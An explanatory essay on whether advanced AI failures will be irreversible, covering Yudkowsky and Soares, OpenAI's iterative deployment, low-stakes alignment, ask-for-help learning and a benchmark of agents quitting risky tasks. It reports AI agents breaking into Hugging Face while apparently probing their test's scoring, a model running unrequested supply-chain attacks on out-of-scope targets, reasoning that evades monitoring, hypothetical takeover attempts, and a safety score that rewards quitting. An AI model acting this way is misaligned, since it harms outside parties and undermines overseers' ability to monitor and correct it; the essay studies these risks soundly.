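Waymo changed its procedure for junctions where the traffic lights are out after a power cut showed what was wrong with it. Engineers correct many systems this way, but it works only if someone can still make the correction after the failure. An *irreversible error* is one after which the system or its makers can't return to where they were. People who build or study advanced AI disagree about whether its worst failures will be irreversible, and so about which failures developers have to foresee.

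### Failures that appear late

Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* defends trying to predict the problems of a very capable AI before anyone has built it. (Arbital was a website that carried much of Yudkowsky's writing on the subject.) The article's main reason is that, in some predicted problems, an AI behaves well until it reaches some level of ability and then behaves worse. In some of these cases the AI forms no bad intention while it is weak, so developers who rely on observation alone will miss the problem at that stage, even if they can read the AI's thoughts perfectly.

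Arbital admits that people may fail to foresee these problems too, and that nobody has explicitly modelled many of them or said at what level of ability they would cause trouble. This is a weakness, because a developer can't do much about a danger that nobody has specified.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case at greater length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides the development of AI into a period when AI could not kill everyone and a later period when it could. Developers can safely test only in the first period whether an AI is *aligned*, meaning that it pursues what they intend, but the alignment has to hold in the second.

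Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it is able to take over to testing a future dictator before he has real power. If you made your colleague Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abused his power, the townspeople could still beat him up, so the trial would reveal little about what he would do with an army. They argue that tricking an AI into believing that it could take over has a similar problem, because an AI weak enough to fall for the trick is a different system from one that finds a real opportunity and understands it in detail.

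A good record in familiar conditions doesn't guarantee that a system will work in new ones. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions in many fields, but it fails at speeds close to that of light. Before anyone could test it at such speeds, the signs of this failure were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

Yudkowsky had earlier argued in *AGI Ruin* that researchers could probably solve AI alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. As an example of what retries allow, he noted that most neural networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid for decades before researchers discovered that a much simpler one, max(*x*, 0), worked far better. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* similarly argues that later engineers could add brakes to steam engines because a mistake only broke the machine or at worst killed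 the driver. Someone who had never heard of brakes would probably not include them on a first attempt that had to succeed.

This is an extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma, in which change eventually becomes impossible as well as expensive. The argument shows that the last step will be untested, but not how likely it is to fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a difference between training and deployment doesn't by itself mean the system will fail. That depends on which features have changed and whether safe behaviour relies on them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed the first time in conditions they couldn't test, as with some space probes, but they attribute this to strong theories that AI researchers don't have.

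### Learning from release

OpenAI, by contrast, argues in *How we think about safety and alignment* that developers can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching what happens, which it calls *iterative deployment*. It argues this because it now regards the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. It used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, in which case developers could only practise for the jump and treat weaker systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already argued that a gradual transition would let people adapt "while the stakes are relatively low".

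OpenAI argues, against the advocates of foresight, that nobody can predict every problem from theory. As an example, it cites its decision in 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It now calls that decision "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputes the example. He argues that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and so was already following the policy it now recommends (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*). He also complains that OpenAI's new statement favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

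The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president, published a direct reply in a series of signed personal views. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* makes three main objections:

- Continuous progress need not be slow. OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's does from the world of the 1500s.
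- Uncertainty about whether a system will kill everyone is a reason to wait. Scientists have no duty to run an experiment that they think may be fatal.
- OpenAI hopes that a capable AI will help solve alignment. Nobody knows whether an AI can become capable enough to do that before it becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

MIRI's second objection is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which wrote that it learns from deployment "rather than *just* theoretical principles" (my emphasis) and also tests its models before release. OpenAI says that if a model's risks become unacceptable, it may keep the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model has developed. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* adds that studying current systems could help governments decide whether the whole field should slow down. But the third objection stands, because none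 of this shows that developers will recognise the dangerous level of ability before they reach it.

Both sides have considered whether an AI might reveal its faults in time for people to correct them. A weak AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10 per cent chance of success if it expected stronger rivals to appear soon. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that such an attempt could warn people, but argues that an AI with a 95 per cent chance of success would still be in a new situation, so a fix that had worked on the weaker AI might not hold.

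*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests taking smaller steps in capability. People would align an AI about as capable as themselves, and that AI would build a slightly more capable successor that it could still trust. Each generation would face a problem much like the one the previous generation faced. But small risks of an unnoticed error add up over many steps, just as the yearly risk of a hundred-year flood adds up over 50 years. Later generations would therefore have to catch earlier mistakes, and an AI that has inherited a mistake may not want to correct it.

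### When no single decision matters much

In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that developers don't need to foresee new situations when the stakes are low. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain the system. Developers can then train the system on decisions as they arise instead of trying to anticipate them. It may do badly for a while after conditions change, but the total harm done while it adapts is small.

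Suppose an AI answers 1,000 customers a day, a bad answer costs at most £20, and engineers retrain the system every night. If a new tax makes every answer wrong, the company loses at most £20,000 before the first retraining, so it doesn't have to foresee the tax. If the AI could also transfer the company's savings of £50 million, it could lose all of that money before engineers retrained it.

Christiano's formal version resembles the regret guarantee for the weather services. Let *ρ* be the most that one decision can matter, *k* the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is for the system's total loss in excess of an aligned system's to grow no faster than *ρk*√*T*. The limit on the average excess loss per decision is then proportional to *ρk*/√*T*. Making four times as many decisions halves this limit, and so does retraining twice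 as often. Mathematicians can prove such a limit for simple learning problems. For neural networks, Christiano has only an informal argument that something similar should hold.

The condition requires that no AI can quickly seize control or corrupt its own training, so it excludes the cases that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. Christiano chose it partly because excluding those cases separates the problem of giving an AI a good objective from the problem of preventing catastrophes.

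Correcting errors after deployment doesn't guarantee safety, even when no single decision can do much harm. Somebody still has to recognise a bad decision, or retraining will reinforce it. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI could still ruin such a world gradually if people couldn't understand what each step was for.

### A vase on the worktop

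Benjamin Plaut, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that developers should accept distribution shift as unavoidable and design systems to act cautiously when they encounter it. Developers can't train a system on every situation it will meet, because the world is too varied and keeps changing. Constant human supervision would need too many people and often be too slow.

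Designers cannot expect every system to generalise correctly. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a worktop that held only mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase in the way. Breaking it could be bad, harmless or even desirable, and the training data fit all three possibilities equally well. The developers could add vases to the training, but the robot would then meet something else that the training had left out.

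This is Mitchell's point about spam applied to values. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a more alarming version, defining "saferous" as safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training but not at deployment, training an AI to be safe also trains it to be saferous, because the data fits both.

The vase example is less convincing for current language models than for Plaut's robot. Their earlier training included a great deal of text about vases, which gives them the prior assumption that owners usually want vases intact. That assumption will settle many cases that the coffee data leave open. Similarly, the saferous example shows that the data permit a saferous AI, but training may still be unlikely to produce one. Plaut's argument is strongest where people disagree about what should happen, or where the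 right answer depends on a fact that only the owner knows.

He says the system should ask in those cases. The developer then doesn't have to foresee the vase, but must give the system a way to notice that the situation is unfamiliar.

### What a mentor can guarantee

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor for help. In each round of their model, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these chances, so performing well on average isn't enough. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

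The first result is that if the mentor could be following any policy, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of situations is almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, each with its own right action, and learning the right action for one kind doesn't help with the others. Over a million rounds, the agent asks 1,000 questions, so it has to guess in at least nine-tenths of the kinds and gets about half of those wrong. That leads to about 450,000 wrong actions. If each has a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has less than a one in 50,000 chance of avoiding one, while the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

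The positive result needs further assumptions:

1. The mentor follows a fixed policy and answers whenever the agent asks.
2. An action that the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*.
3. The agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set is simple enough for an agent to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes.

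The agent weights the candidate policies by how well they have matched the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor what to do at random times, and also whenever its chosen action would be unlike anything the mentor has done in a similar situation. Plaut and colleagues proved that, as the number of rounds grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which the agent asks approaches zero.

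The mentor has to recognise a safe action when the agent asks about a particular situation, but doesn't need to foresee anything. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, as the earlier one was to the best weather service. If the mentor has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the agent's guaranteed chance approaches 60 per cent. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI where no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

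The agent may also need a very long time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit on the gap shrinks in proportion to *T* raised to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of quantities that describe a situation. With one quantity, a million times as many rounds make the limit 100 times smaller and cut the share of rounds with questions to a tenth of what it was. With ten quantities, the same increase only halves the limit and cuts the share of rounds with questions by 28 per cent. A camera image has millions of quantities, so the theorem is little practical assurance for a robot unless something first reduces each image to a few relevant features.

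*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to agents whose actions change their surroundings permanently. This covers the case Richens and colleagues excluded, in which a robot can wreck the machine it is meant to repair. But both theorems assume that help comes immediately, and a low average rate of questions doesn't rule out a backlog like the one that held up Waymo's cars.

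### Letting an agent stop

Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar has proved difficult. Tu Trinh, Plaut and colleagues tested agents that could ask for help in the game CoinRun, with the coin moved from its usual place. Sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs did poorly, probably because a level with a moved coin looks much like any other. A simple rule worked better, which was to ask for help after spending a while on a level without finishing it. That rule helps in a game, where wasted time does no harm, but a robot about to knock over a vase would ask too late.

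Language models can describe their own doubts, so developers can tell them to stop when they are unsure. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks. The users' instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one example, a user asks an agent to send all his Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Another language model simulated the bank accounts, door locks and medical records, and made the situations as difficult as it could.

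Each model did the tasks with ordinary instructions, with a reminder that it could quit, and with a detailed instruction to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Scores for safety and helpfulness ran from 0 to 3. The reminder alone raised safety by an average of 0.17. The detailed instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table compares ordinary instructions with the detailed instruction for four of the models.

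| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness was small, but it varied between models. For the six commercial models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by 0.10, while the six open models mostly did not follow the instruction and changed little. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell by more than a quarter.

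The safety score is also biased towards quitting, because it counts only risky actions that the agent carried out. An agent that quit every task at once would get full marks. The helpfulness score is a better test. It barely fell, partly because most of these models scored only about 1 out of 3 before anyone told them to quit, so they had little useful work to lose. Bonagiri and colleagues also used one of the tested models, Qwen 3 32B, to do the scoring.

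The instruction is still easy to add and seems worth including where an agent can do permanent damage. Its author didn't know the test tasks, so the gain didn't come from anticipating them. The author had to foresee only that an agent would sometimes lack the information to act safely. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a crude response and suggest that a better agent would ask a question and carry on.

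### Rules and judgement

A developer who can't list the situations an AI will meet still has to decide how to instruct it. Anthropic writes in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, that rules make behaviour more predictable, violations easier to spot and a model harder to manipulate, and that they don't depend on the model's good sense. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and a model that follows a rule rigidly may defeat the rule's purpose.

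Anthropic also worries that training Claude to follow narrow rules could change what it cares about. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping people. The company therefore mostly explains its reasons and relies on Claude's judgement. It keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties, for cases where a mistake would be so severe that predictability matters more than case-by-case judgement. It accepts that these prohibitions may occasionally give the wrong answer.

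OpenAI likewise says that it can't turn every human value into a rule, because many values depend on context and culture. But it publishes detailed policies and trains its models to reason about them.

In a similar debate in law, Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a rule, such as a speed limit, requires lawmakers to decide beforehand what is allowed, while a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves much of that decision to a court afterwards. Writing a rule is worth the effort for situations that come up often, but a standard takes less work for rare and varied ones, which are also the hardest to foresee.

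A court decides after the accident, with evidence and a right of appeal, but an AI agent choosing between two Bitcoin addresses decides alone and may act before anyone can review its reasoning. Relying on an AI's judgement also assumes that training has given the model good values, and the saferous example shows why good behaviour in training can't prove that. Every copy of a model shares the same weaknesses, so one bad habit of judgement can affect millions of conversations. A faulty rule would spread just as widely, but people can read it and look for the fault before release.

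Anthropic's compromise depends on predicting which kinds of mistake would be catastrophic, which is much easier than listing everything users will ask. The model would still have to use its own judgement about any kind of catastrophe that Anthropic didn't list.

### A break-in and two tests

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. The developers had not released the agents for this purpose, but an error during testing still affected an outside company. Mistakes had therefore stopped being safe earlier than the developers supposed.

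The damage was limited enough for OpenAI to learn from it. OpenAI built a new test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when a hacking task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target in 48 per cent of cases and the newer Astra in none.

The UK AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking in a different test. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target gets from someone else. In a full simulation, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

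| | OpenAI's test | The institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as a failure | Going beyond the authorised target | Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets |
| Version of Astra | The model OpenAI announced | A version from before release |
| Safeguards | Production safeguards off for Sol, not specified for Astra | OpenAI's cyber classifiers off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
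| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The two results can both be true. The institute counted completed attacks, and Astra is better at hacking than Sol, so some of the difference may reflect skill rather than willingness. Sol could have attempted more attacks than it finished. OpenAI may also have improved the version the institute tested before announcing Astra. Customers also use the model with safeguards that the institute had switched off.

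Still, OpenAI designed its test around a failure it had already seen, so a score of zero is good evidence only about failures of that kind. The strength of that evidence also depends on the number of attempts. If there were 100, a model that breaks the rules 3 per cent of the time would have about one chance in twenty of scoring zero. The institute's result suggests that what the model learned didn't fully carry over to a different opportunity to break the rules, at least in the earlier version.

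OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked it to evade monitoring. This matters for correcting errors after deployment, because developers who can't see why a model misbehaved will find it harder to build the next test.

### What the law expects makers to foresee

The European Union's AI Act gives the makers of high-risk systems duties both before and after sale. The maker of such a system, for example software that ranks job applicants, must identify its known and reasonably foreseeable risks. These include risks from the intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The maker wouldn't normally have to anticipate far-fetched uses, but it should expect a busy manager to reject everyone with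 a low score without reading the applications.

After sale, the maker must collect and analyse data on the system's performance to look for risks it had missed. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the worst cases. These duties reinforce each other, because once the industry knows about an incident that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, similar incidents become foreseeable. After July 2026, a developer would struggle to claim that nobody could have expected an agent to leave its test environment.

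An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed most of the high-risk duties when it came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

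The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance. A maker normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change to an approved device. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission. Congress explicitly authorised this in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

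Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan could allow the company to retrain it for a third make, provided that the new version still finds at least 90 per cent of the strokes in 500 test scans. The company has to foresee that hospitals will buy different scanners and decide beforehand what would count as success, but it doesn't have to know what the new scanner's images will look like. Similarly, under the EU Act, if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment don't require a second one.

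If the company later finds that the program misses strokes in patients with metal implants, and the plan didn't cover the retraining needed to fix this, the company may need a new review before it can release the correction. The review protects patients from a badly tested fix, but until the review is finished, patients with implants have to rely on the faulty version or go without the program.
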